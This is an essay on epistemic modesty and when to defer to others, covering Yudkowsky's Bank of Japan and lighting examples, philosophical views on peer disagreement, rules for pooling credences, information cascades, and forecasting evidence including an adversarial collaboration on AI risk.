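Yudkowsky's best example of when to defer to others is the relative prices of large companies' shares over a few months. Thousands of well-paid people look for errors in these prices and soon find out whether they were right. Anyone who spots an underpriced share is free to buy it, which pushes the price up. So if Yudkowsky thinks he has found a mistake in these prices, he assumes he is wrong.

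He felt differently about the Bank of Japan. Before 2013 he believed it was costing the country trillions of dollars in economic growth by creating too little money. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. An outsider who knew better couldn't profit by betting against Japanese shares, because their prices already reflected the bad policy, and such a bet wouldn't have changed the policy. The mistake could therefore last for years even if many people saw it.

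This shows only that the bank's expertise was weaker evidence than it seemed, not that the bank was wrong. Yudkowsky based that claim on the work of economists who wrote blogs, particularly Scott Sumner. He had seen some of them make correct predictions, and their argument made sense to him as far as he could follow it.

Almost every institution has some bad incentives, so people who want an excuse to ignore experts can almost always find one. Yudkowsky warns against this, and says that seeing failure everywhere is as serious a mistake as never seeing it. He also thinks it is much easier to pick the right side in a dispute between experts than to outdo them, just as it is easier to guess who will win a 50-kilometre race than to win it. He expects most people to improve substantially on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, after years of work. About once a year, he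 thinks, they might combine other people's unconventional ideas into something that works better for them than the standard option.

One of Yudkowsky's own attempts was to treat his wife's severe winter depression. A light box hadn't helped her, but sunshine in Chile had. He could find no studies of much brighter indoor lighting. He could have inferred that it didn't work, since otherwise doctors would recommend it, but he spent about $600 and put up 130 bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter. They improved less the next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient's improvement doesn't show that the treatment works in general, but the test was cheap and quick. A modest person could have run it too, because Beckstead makes an exception for bets with a large upside and little to lose.

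### What happened in Japan

In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, began buying huge amounts of government bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been falling but then grew by 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation of his view.

But real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis, and official figures show no obvious change in its trend afterwards. Ryozo Himino, a deputy governor of the bank, summarised the bank's own review of the period in *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy* (2025), reporting that the economy recovered after 2013 and prices stopped falling, but inflation didn't reach the bank's 2% target. Himino blames the earlier deflation on many things besides monetary policy, including companies' debts, a banking crisis and a shrinking, ageing population. A friend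 had suggested the ageing population to Yudkowsky as another explanation for Japan's slump.

More careful studies suggest that the new policy did help. Carrière-Swallow, Kindberg-Hanlon and Smirnov (2025), in *Macroeconomic Effects and Spillovers from Bank of Japan Unconventional Monetary Policy*, found that this kind of easing raised economic activity and lowered unemployment. The bank's staff estimated that the stimulus had raised GDP by as much as 1.8% on average between April 2013 and early 2024, and inflation by as much as 0.7 percentage points (The Japan Times, 2024). Japan's GDP was about $5 trillion a year, so the gain would be up to $90 billion a year, or roughly $1 trillion over eleven years. This is the most favourable figure in a study by the bank's own economists. Sumner also thinks the policy raised real GDP, but considers "trillions of dollars" excessive.

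Economists still disagree about the size of the effect. Shioji (2026), in *Reflecting on Japan's "Transcendental" Monetary Policy*, thinks it was greatest in the 2020s, when prices were rising worldwide and the bank unexpectedly did not raise interest rates. He has seen no credible evidence that prolonging such a policy is effective. According to Kihara (2024), in *BOJ bids final farewell to Kuroda's radical policy experiment*, the bank itself admitted that the stimulus had changed consumers' psychology less than planned, and warned of harmful side effects.

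Yudkowsky was therefore probably right that Japan needed an easier monetary policy, but he exaggerated the benefits and misread the evidence for his view. Even a real jump in growth would have been weak evidence, because many other things affect an economy in any one year. An amateur who can choose a sensible side in an expert dispute may still be a poor judge of how that choice turned out. This matters for his method, which depends on people learning from results.

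The example also involves less immodesty than it seems to. Nobel laureates had criticised the bank, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should create more money. A modest person could have noticed this, trusted the economists with the best records, and reached the same conclusion without following the argument. Yudkowsky acknowledges the earlier criticism but replies that the bank kept to its policy anyway, so we shouldn't be surprised when respected institutions make large mistakes.

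### When Yudkowsky deferred

Yudkowsky thinks deference is right when he has specific evidence for it. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, wanted to teach people not to persist with failing projects just because they had already invested in them. He wanted to write a detailed script for local groups to follow, while Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. She still disagreed after hearing his reasons, but he was confident that his judgement was better. The script took two months to write and failed when a group leader tried it.

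Yudkowsky was surprised, not that Salamon might know more about some subject, but that he had been wrong about which of them was thinking more clearly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging this, so Cowen and Hanson's argument against disagreement applied to the two of them. He now hesitates to disagree with her, especially once she has heard his reasons. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. He doubts that one of Bostrom's ideas about AI is useful, but reconsiders it from time to time because Bostrom thinks it might be.

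He adds that deferring to the person with the better reputation would have led to the same failure, because at the time an outsider would have considered him the greater expert. But a modest outsider might have told them both to ask an experienced teacher.

A *Book review* of *Inadequate Equilibria* on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that Yudkowsky goes too far in opposing the outside view, which means estimating from how similar cases have turned out. Yudkowsky says the outside view fails in new situations where different causes are at work. The reviewer agrees instead with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the best forecasters look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique, and combine what they find with their own analysis. The reviewer accepts that modesty does harm in some areas but is not convinced that it does so in general.

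### Does the evidence still count?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two peers who have studied the same evidence for a hypothesis. The evidence supports a credence of 20%. One peer has judged it correctly and is at 20%, while the other has badly overestimated it and is at 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, regardless of what the evidence supports. Kelly objects that the peers' opinions have then "completely swamped" the evidence.

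Kelly proposes the total evidence view, on which people should consider the original evidence together with how each of them responded to it. The person at 80% should then move much further than the person at 20%. They now have the same total evidence, and Kelly assumes for the sake of argument that it permits only one rational credence, so they should end up at the same number, somewhere below 50%.

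Kelly also considers two peers who both make mistakes. The evidence supports a credence of 30%, but one peer arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. The equal-weight view tells them to settle on 80% and implies that it would be unreasonable to be any less confident. Two bad judgements have apparently produced a rational belief. The problem gets worse if we apply the same reasoning to one person. If the opinions of two peers determine what they should believe, the opinion of someone who hasn't yet met a peer should determine what she should believe, and whatever credence she had arrived at would be the rational one.

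An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) suggests a reply. Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, although he has five pets. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. This is a reasonable response to what he found, but his new belief is still irrational. In the same way, the two mistaken peers may be right to compromise even though 80% is unreasonable. Kelly anticipates this reply and says it creates another problem, because in his first example both peers would end up at 50% with exactly the same evidence, yet only the one who started at 20% would be reasonable.

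### Testing the views on a restaurant bill

Kelly had taken a stronger position in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a peer's belief is evidence about what the shared evidence supports, but not further evidence for the claim itself. Treating it as further evidence would mean counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has judged the evidence correctly can therefore ignore a peer's disagreement. Philosophers call this the right-reasons view.

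I think this charge of double counting is weaker than the one Lewis makes. A peer has also read the evidence, so their belief can reveal an error in the first reading. Similarly, two people who weigh the same parcel learn more about its weight than either would alone.

Suppose $43 is the correct answer in Christensen's restaurant case. On the right-reasons view, the friend who got $43 can remain confident, and only the one who got $45 should change her mind. On the total evidence view, both should give some weight to the disagreement but still favour $43, because the bill supports it. On the equal-weight view, they should favour neither answer until someone checks.

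The equal-weight view seems the most sensible here, because the friend who got $45 also believes that she did the sum correctly. The encyclopedia describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to maths problems. When they do, each is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the other 20%. If Danny stays certain of his answer in these cases, his average squared error is 0.6, but if he gives it a credence of 40%, the error falls to 0.24. He would do better still by staying certain only when he had calculated correctly, but he can't follow that rule without already knowing the answer.

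Kelly could reply that he is describing what makes a belief rational, not offering a method. People should believe what their evidence supports, even though they can't always tell what that is. This is consistent, but it gives the friends at the table little help. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge "ingenious" but maintains that the equal-weight view, or something close to it, must be correct. *More hope for conciliationism* describes why the problem is hard to settle. If we change our minds, we seem to ignore the original evidence, and if we don't, we seem to ignore the evidence that we may have made a mistake.

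Some philosophers defend standing firm on other grounds. Peter van Inwagen suggests that a person may have an insight she can't communicate to her opponent. Richard Feldman answers with a story about two people with equally good eyesight who look at the same lawn. One seems to see the dean there and the other sees nobody. Each has an experience the other can't share, but neither has a reason to think their own is the accurate one, so both should become much less confident.

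Standing firm is easier to defend when a belief was very well supported before the disagreement. Suppose you think Taylor is as likely as you are to be right about whether the climate is warming, because she knows the same facts and respects the same experts. You therefore expect her to agree with you, and you can also think, before you hear her opinion, that if she denied that the climate is warming, there would be a 95% chance that she was the one who was wrong. The friends in the restaurant can't think this about each other, because each knows that people often get mental arithmetic wrong.

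## How to combine beliefs, and what deference costs a group

Advocates of modesty often tell peers to average their credences. Suppose two peers start at 50%, each finds a separate piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Averaging leaves them at 70%, but both should move to about 84%, because the two pieces of evidence together are stronger than either alone. How people should combine their credences therefore depends on where those credences came from, which is harder to trace when many people defer to each other.

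### Multiplying the odds

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 70% gives odds of 7 to 3. If someone started at even odds, her evidence must be 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the two peers' pieces of evidence are independent once we know the truth, we can multiply these ratios. The result is 49/9, which is a probability of 49/58, or 84%. For any two credences p and q, the formula is

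> pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this rule Upco. It can leave both people more confident than either was before, which averaging never does. In an example they take from Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug, and an equally good colleague works it out separately and is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident even though her colleague agrees, whereas Upco would make her 99.9% sure. That figure assumes that the doctors make mistakes independently. If both used the same misprinted table, the second opinion would be worth much less.

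The formula also assumes a prior of 50%. With any other prior, it counts the prior twice, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Dividing the combined odds by the prior odds corrects this. Ames and Boyd, the doctors with the blood test and the scan, had odds of 1 and 1/36. Multiplying these gives odds of 1/36, a probability of 2.7%, which is far too low because both doctors had already allowed for the disease being rare. Dividing by the prior odds of 1/9 gives odds of 1/4, a probability of 20%, which is what someone who had seen both results would believe.

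### When averaging works

Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Another method averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. The table compares both methods with Upco.

| Two credences | Linear pooling | Average of log-odds | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% and 40% | 60% | 62% | 73% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |

The last row shows that linear pooling barely distinguishes an unlikely event from an extremely unlikely one. If the second person had said one in a million, the linear average would still be 5%.

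Tammet and colleagues show that linear pooling is exactly right when each credence describes a different case and we don't know which case applies. In the earlier example of the 10,000 trees, for instance, Adam's figure was right for half the trees and Beatrice's for the other half. If Adam and Beatrice had instead both started at 50% and each examined a different part of the tree, Upco's 73% would be better than linear pooling's 60%.

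In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the right way to combine beliefs depends on whether people have the same information. If every member of a climate panel has read the same studies and gives a claim a 90% probability, the panel should also say 90%. But if each has private evidence that raised her credence to 90% from a much lower prior, the panel should be more confident than any of its members.

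For shared information, Dietrich and List prefer averaging log-odds to linear pooling because the result doesn't depend on when new evidence arrives. This avoids the objection to compromise described earlier. Linear pooling gave Adam and Beatrice 86% or 83%, depending on when the evidence arrived, but averaging their log-odds gives 87% either way. Dietrich and List think linear pooling is justified only as a fair procedure, for example when a committee wants its report to represent all its members.

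Easwaran and colleagues also object that linear pooling doesn't preserve agreement about independence. Suppose one person thinks that each of two coins has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, another thinks that each has a 2/3 chance, and both consider the tosses independent. Averaging their credences makes the tosses dependent, because seeing one coin land heads raises the pooled credence that the other will from 1/2 to 5/9. Yet this increase is correct if one of the two people is right about both coins and we don't know which, since the first head is evidence for the person who expected more heads. Whether the loss of independence is a fault again depends on why they disagree.

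The strongest general argument for multiplying is that the result doesn't depend on the order in which people hear opinions. Someone at 30% who meets a peer at 50% and then one at 80%, averaging each time, ends up at 60%. In the other order, she ends up at 52.5%. She could avoid this by remembering all three original numbers, but that doesn't help when the opinions are about different claims. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) imagine a voter who reads columns about two election candidates, one after the other, and after each adjusts her credence that her party will win a majority. They prove that, among rules that treat the two people alike and meet three other mild conditions, only Upco guarantees the same final credence whichever column she reads first.

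But an answer that comes out the same in either order can still be wrong. If the voter and both columnists relied on the same poll, Upco would count that poll several times. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't recommend Upco for every situation.

### Extremizing

Most groups have partly overlapping information, so they need a rule between averaging and multiplying. When Ann and Bob had each seen the coin of unknown bias land heads once, they should have raised their probability of heads on the next toss from 67% to 75%. Averaging leaves them at 67%, and Upco gives 80%. Upco goes too far because both tosses are evidence about the same bias, so they aren't independent given the result of the next toss.

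(Ann and Bob could still get 75% by multiplying if they compared their whole opinions about the coin's bias, meaning the probability that each gives to every possible bias. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) uses a general result of this kind, due to Dietrich. When people have opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.)

Forecasters use a method called extremizing, in which they average everyone's log-odds and multiply the result by a factor greater than 1. For two people, a factor of 1 gives plain averaging and a factor of 2 gives Upco. The coin needs a factor of about 1.6. In larger groups, the factor matters a great deal. If ten people all say 70%, a factor of 1.5 gives 78%, while a factor of 10, which would be correct if their evidence were fully independent, gives 99.98%.

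Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, showed that the best extremizing factor is larger when the forecasters' information overlaps less. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from people who work closely together need little extremizing, while forecasts from people with very different sources need a lot. Teams of superforecasters, the most accurate people in a forecasting tournament, have already told each other most of what they know. This fits the finding in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) that such a team's average forecast often needs almost no extremizing.

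Extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior, which isn't always 50%. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and two doctors with independent evidence each put one patient's chance of having it at 20%. Both have found signs of the disease, so their combined estimate should be above 20%, and the corrected formula gives 36%. Moving the forecast away from 50% would instead push it below 20%.

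### Shared errors

Averaging also works less well than it seems when people make the same mistakes. If n people's estimates each have an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

> σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows, because averaging doesn't cancel errors that everyone shares. The table shows the standard error of the average, as a multiple of one person's σ.

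| People | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people are only about as accurate as three people with independent errors. In the example of the sweets in a jar, where one guess was typically off by 200, the average of a hundred guesses would be off by 111 instead of 20. So a modest person who just counts how many people agree can greatly overestimate the strength of a consensus.

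Listening to someone less accurate can also help. Suppose an outsider's errors are twice as large as those of a typical member of the hundred, but independent of theirs. If we give her the best weight, about 7%, the standard error falls to 0.53σ. Adding more members like the first hundred could never bring it below 0.55σ.

Forecasts by language models give mixed evidence on how much combining helps. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping, and combined pairs within each group, learning the best weights from earlier questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Each group had about 70 pairs, so this doesn't mean that most pairs would do as well. Adding more forecasters didn't consistently help.

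*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament on new business ventures in which combined forecasts rarely did better than the best individual forecaster. Combining the best human expert with the best model gave worse results than the model alone, and so did combining all 20 models. The forecasts were combined in simple ways that gave weaker forecasters too much influence. But an average may still be the safest option for someone who doesn't know in advance which forecaster will be best.

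### Whose opinions count?

A modest person has to choose a group of experts before she can combine their opinions. The people who know most about a subject may have chosen it because of what they already believed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 doctors believe in an unconventional therapy, and half of them specialise in it, along with 5% of the other doctors. Then 50 of the 95 specialists believe in the therapy, compared with 10% of all doctors, although nobody has changed their mind.

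Neither poll settles whether the therapy works. It would be more informative to know how many sceptics became believers after studying it, and how many believers stopped believing in it. Lewis similarly suggests checking whether members of one expert group tend to adopt the other's view when the two groups talk.

A group can also be expert on most of a question but not on the part that matters. Lewis gives the example of astronomers who thought it was impossible to travel to space. They agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration space travel required, but knew much less about whether a rocket could produce it. A modest person could have divided the question and asked the right experts about each part.

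Dividing questions also gives people more ways to get the answer they want. Lewis imagines a Christian who accepts the scientific consensus that Jesus did not rise from the dead naturally, but says that the real question is whether he rose supernaturally and that philosophers of religion are the experts on that. Lewis admits that everyone has to start with some judgement of their own about who counts as a peer, though they can revise it later.

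The economist Scott Sumner, in *You can’t have it both ways*, proposes leaving the choice to a prediction market, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. To find out in 1990 whether the Higgs boson existed, he would have preferred a market's estimate to one physicist's. Traders know less physics, but they "know whom to ask", and they lose money if they ask the wrong people. Prediction markets don't help with questions that will never have an agreed answer, such as whether God exists.

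### How a group can copy its way into error

Deference can also stop a group from using what its members know. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described one way this happens, the information cascade.

Imagine that doctors take turns choosing between two drugs, A and B, which initially seem equally good. Each doctor has private evidence that favours the better drug 70% of the time. Each sees earlier doctors' choices, but not their evidence.

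1. The first doctor follows her own evidence.
2. If the second doctor's evidence favours the same drug, he chooses it too. If it favours the other drug, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we can assume that he follows his own.
3. If the first two both chose A, the third doctor should choose A even if her own evidence favours B, because she has two pieces of evidence for A and one for B.
4. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her evidence. The fourth doctor is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

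The first two doctors both choose the better drug 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both choose the worse one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two. The probability that everyone eventually copies the wrong choice is therefore 9/(49 + 9), or about 16%.

The cascade is right 84% of the time, whether there are a hundred doctors or a million. That is the same accuracy as two peers who combine their evidence when each one's evidence is right 70% of the time. If 101 doctors had instead pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 50,000 cases.

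None of the doctors made a mistake. When the third doctor's evidence conflicts with two earlier choices, she has a 70% chance of being right if she copies them and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Deferring is best for her patient, but it hides her evidence from every later doctor.

Suppose the first 11 doctors all followed their own evidence, and everyone else copied the majority of those 11. The majority would be right 92% of the time. Among 1,000 doctors, about 75 more would choose correctly on average than in the cascade, although the first 11 would do slightly worse.

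The doctors could also avoid the problem without anyone choosing a worse drug. If they announced exact credences, the third would say 93% or 70%, depending on her evidence, and the fourth could tell which evidence she had. Cascades happen because a choice between two drugs reveals so little about the evidence behind it. People who defer do less harm if they also say how confident they are and why.

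### Reporting two credences

Exact credences cause a different problem when listeners don't know whether they already reflect other people's views. In an example of Lewis's, Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% out of modesty after hearing Adam's 80%, but Adam doesn't move. Charlie then arrives with a credence of 40%, averages it with the 80% and 60% he hears, and gets 60%. He would have got 53% if he had known Beatrice's original figure, but by using her updated one he counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

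The error grows if more people join. Suppose 99 people would each say 40% from their own reading of the evidence, but each in turn averages that figure with all the credences announced so far. They all end up at 60%. The public sees one person at 80% and 99 at 60%, although the average of their own readings is 40.4%. One stubborn person has moved the group's average by almost 20 percentage points.

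Repeated multiplication is even worse. If two peers correctly move from 70% to 84% and then treat each other's new credence as fresh evidence, they will go to 97% and then to 99.9%, though neither has learned anything more. Ideal Bayesians avoid this because they keep track of the evidence each announcement already reflects.

To remedy this, Lewis proposes that people report their inside view separately from their all-things-considered credence. Beatrice can say, "My own reading of the evidence gives 40%, but I believe 60% once I count Adam's opinion." Charlie can then combine the three inside views. Lewis thinks the inside view is usually the more useful one to publish, and that the all-things-considered credence is mainly for a person's own decisions.

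This stops people from counting reported opinions twice, but it doesn't make the inside views independent. Beatrice and Charlie may have learned about trees from the same book. People may also struggle to say what they would have thought if they had never heard anyone else's opinion, especially on subjects they have discussed for years. Writing down a credence before a discussion starts would help.

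### Researchers who hold out

Deference can hide evidence that people already have, as in a cascade, and it can also stop them from collecting more. Suppose a standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the new one's cure rate. If the first trial has ten patients, there is a 17% chance that the new treatment cures fewer than half of them. If every doctor then defers to the result and goes back to the standard treatment, nobody will discover the mistake. If a few stubborn doctors keep using the new treatment until they have treated 100 patients, the chance that it has cured fewer than half of them falls to under 2%.

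The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with computer models in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists repeatedly chose whichever of two methods they thought better, and learned from their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. Groups in which everyone saw all the results reached agreement faster but settled on the worse method more often, because a run of unlucky results could turn everyone away from the better one at once. Groups did better if scientists saw only some of each other's results, or if they started with strong opinions that took a lot of evidence to change. But scientists with both strong opinions and few connections could stay divided for a very long time.

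Zollman's historical example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If a few more researchers had kept testing the idea after 1954, patients might have received better treatment decades earlier.

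Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks proved in 2011 that a way of learning can fail for a scientist working alone but lead a group to the truth, and vice versa. So we can't judge a policy of deference only by whether it makes each person more accurate. However, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that the advantage of limited communication appears only in a fairly narrow range of Zollman's models, where the problem is hard and there are few scientists or they have little data. The models show that a group can benefit when some scientists don't defer, but not how many should do so in a real field.

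Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?* gives an argument that doesn't depend on simulations. Daoust imagines 99 jurors who each reach the right verdict 90% of the time, vote without discussion and make mistakes independently. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. Each juror should therefore trust the jury's verdict more than her own. But the jury is this reliable only because its members judge the evidence in their own ways. Daoust concludes that a juror may keep using a method she knows isn't the best available, and defer once the verdict is public.

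The 99.99% figure depends on jurors making independent errors, which is unlikely when they have all heard the same trial. If 5% of trials include a forgery convincing enough to fool nearly every juror, the majority can't be right much more than 95% of the time. The rest of the argument still holds as long as the jury is more reliable than its individual members.

Sumner follows a similar rule in economics. He argues for monetary offset, the theory that a central bank will cancel out the effect of government spending on total demand. He also says he is probably wrong about this, because most economists disagree. He still defends it because he reached it independently, and would be "of no use to society" if he only repeated the consensus. But in a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says that if he became dictator he would carry out the policy most economists favour, because he sees "no objective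 reason" to prefer his view to Paul Krugman's. Yudkowsky relied on Sumner's work when he concluded that the Bank of Japan was wrong, so he trusted Sumner's inside view more than Sumner says he would trust it himself.

One of Sumner's readers objected that a Bayesian should have only one level of belief, which takes everything into account. Sumner replied that merging the two levels would destroy useful information, and that the question of which one he really believes has no answer. He could keep both levels and still say that he believes the all-things-considered credence, while his inside view is a report of what his own research suggests. He can publish that report without betting on it, just as a juror can vote to acquit while accepting that the majority is probably right to convict.

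The rule also answers much of the worry that modest people would stop looking for new ideas. Lewis compares them to investors in index funds, who rely on other people to work out what shares are worth. A modest scientist can spend years on a theory she thinks has a 10% chance of being true, because a small chance of an important discovery may be worth more than another confirmation of the standard view. This requires universities and funders to reward her for trying, even though she will probably fail.

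It may also be too much to ask of most people. Lewis suspects that many scientists couldn't devote their lives to an idea they expected to be wrong, and that some discoveries depend on overconfidence. He suggests a division of labour in which overconfident people look for new ideas and well-calibrated people judge them. He also passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion for testing those ideas. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion moves significantly towards the contrarian's, and the contrarian pays if it doesn't.

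## What people do when they learn that others disagree

Zollman's models suggest that a group can suffer if its members defer to each other too readily. In experiments, however, people more often give other people's judgements too little weight than too much.

### A laboratory test with urns

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave 48 students a problem much like the ones in agreement theorems. They showed the students four urns, each with two compartments of four balls, and secretly picked one urn at random. The students had to bet on whether that urn belonged to group 1 or group 2.

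| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 green, 1 red | 3 white, 1 black | 1 |
| B | 3 red, 1 green | 3 black, 1 white | 1 |
| C | 3 green, 1 red | 3 black, 1 white | 2 |
| D | 3 red, 1 green | 3 white, 1 black | 2 |

Each student first saw a private draw from the red and green compartment. A student who sees a red ball should think the urn is probably B or D. But B and D are in different groups, so her credence in each group should stay at 50%. All the students then watched the same 14 public draws. They bet after every draw, under rules that paid them best if their bets matched their credences.

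In half of the 24 games, all the public draws came from the black and white compartment. Suppose these draws make it almost certain that white is the main colour, so the urn is A or D. A student who saw a red ball should now be 75% sure of group 2, and one who saw a green ball should be 75% sure of group 1. Evidence they both saw has moved them from agreement to 50 percentage points apart, although neither has made a mistake. As expected, disagreement grew in these games. In the other half, the public draws came from both compartments, so the students could also see whether the urn held more red or green balls, and disagreement became less common.

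After the last draw, the students learned how many bets the six people in their session had placed on each group so far, and then bet once more. If everyone had bet sensibly, these totals would have revealed the private draws. Suppose four students saw green and two saw red, and everyone knows that white is the main colour. The six draws together make group 1 nine times as likely as group 2, so the two who saw red should go from 75% sure of group 2 to 90% sure of group 1.

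Students still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games, although only 16 of the 144 final decisions went against the majority. Practice didn't help, because the number of such decisions rose from two in the students' first game to five in their second and nine in their third. The majority had favoured the correct group in 21 of the 24 games, so the students would usually have been right to follow it.

Andreoni and Mylovanov also estimated how much the earlier bets affected the final ones. Students gave each of their own bets as much weight as 2.6 bets by other people, when they should have weighted them equally. About a fifth of the students accounted for most of this difference. They had already favoured one group after their first private draw, which gave them no information about the groups, and they later gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of other people's. The other students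 gave their own bets about 1.5 times the weight of other people's, a difference that could be due to chance.

The students who reasoned worst also learned least from others. Everyone had seen the urns, so different priors can't easily explain why they disagreed. Andreoni and Mylovanov think the students doubted each other's reasoning. The students accepted evidence about the red and green balls when they saw public draws, but discounted it when they had to infer the draws from other people's bets. Some discounting was reasonable, because a fifth of the students made mistakes. The public draws were also slightly stronger evidence, because about seven of them came from the red and green compartment, while each student had only five other people's draws to infer.

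### Following others and taking advice

The economist Georg Weizsäcker found a similar bias in 2010 when he re-analysed experiments on information cascades. According to Andreoni and Mylovanov, the subjects gave their own information about twice the weight they gave other people's, and many lost money as a result.

These experiments show what people do and what would have earned them more, but they don't show that the group would have gained if everyone had copied more. As with the doctors choosing between two drugs, a bias towards one's own evidence can delay a cascade while leaving the people who have it somewhat worse off.

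Psychologists have studied advice more directly by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people gave considerably more weight to their own estimate than to the other person's. In studies of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice.

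Moving 30% of the way toward the other person's estimate would be almost as accurate as averaging the two. Suppose two people's estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging reduces the error to 0.71σ, and moving 30% of the way reduces it to 0.76σ. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that the average distance people move is misleading, because many people don't move at all and some adopt the advice completely. Someone who keeps her own estimate seven times in ten and takes the other person's three times in ten also moves 30% of the way on average, but her typical error is still σ, so she gains no accuracy from having a second estimate.

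### What forecasting records show

Forecasters predict events outside the laboratory, and we can later check who was right. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected and scored forecasts, and later identified the superforecasters.

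Both sides of the dispute over modesty can use superforecasters as evidence. Superforecasters show that some people are better judges than others, so giving everyone equal weight would be a mistake, and a person with a good enough record can reasonably trust herself over a crowd. But this trust is reasonable because of her record, which outsiders can also see, and few people who feel sure of their own judgement have ever tracked how often they are right.

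Combining forecasts also tends to improve them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds were generally well calibrated but biased in some high-stakes areas.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median would have beaten about five in six participants, and nobody could have known beforehand who the others would be.

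Neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. This favours modesty about one's own reasoning, but someone who deferred to these forecasters would have done no better than by extending the trend, since even the median forecast did not beat that rule.

It also matters whose forecasts go into the average. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs almost matched a team of ten professional forecasters, finishing 0.26 points per question behind. A team of all 274 programs finished 12 points behind. Averaging a few good forecasters can therefore work much better than averaging a crowd, provided one knows which forecasters are good.

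### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the danger from AI. To find out why, in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their dispute. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the collaboration, and a journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

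The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

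| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't what had changed their minds. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments.

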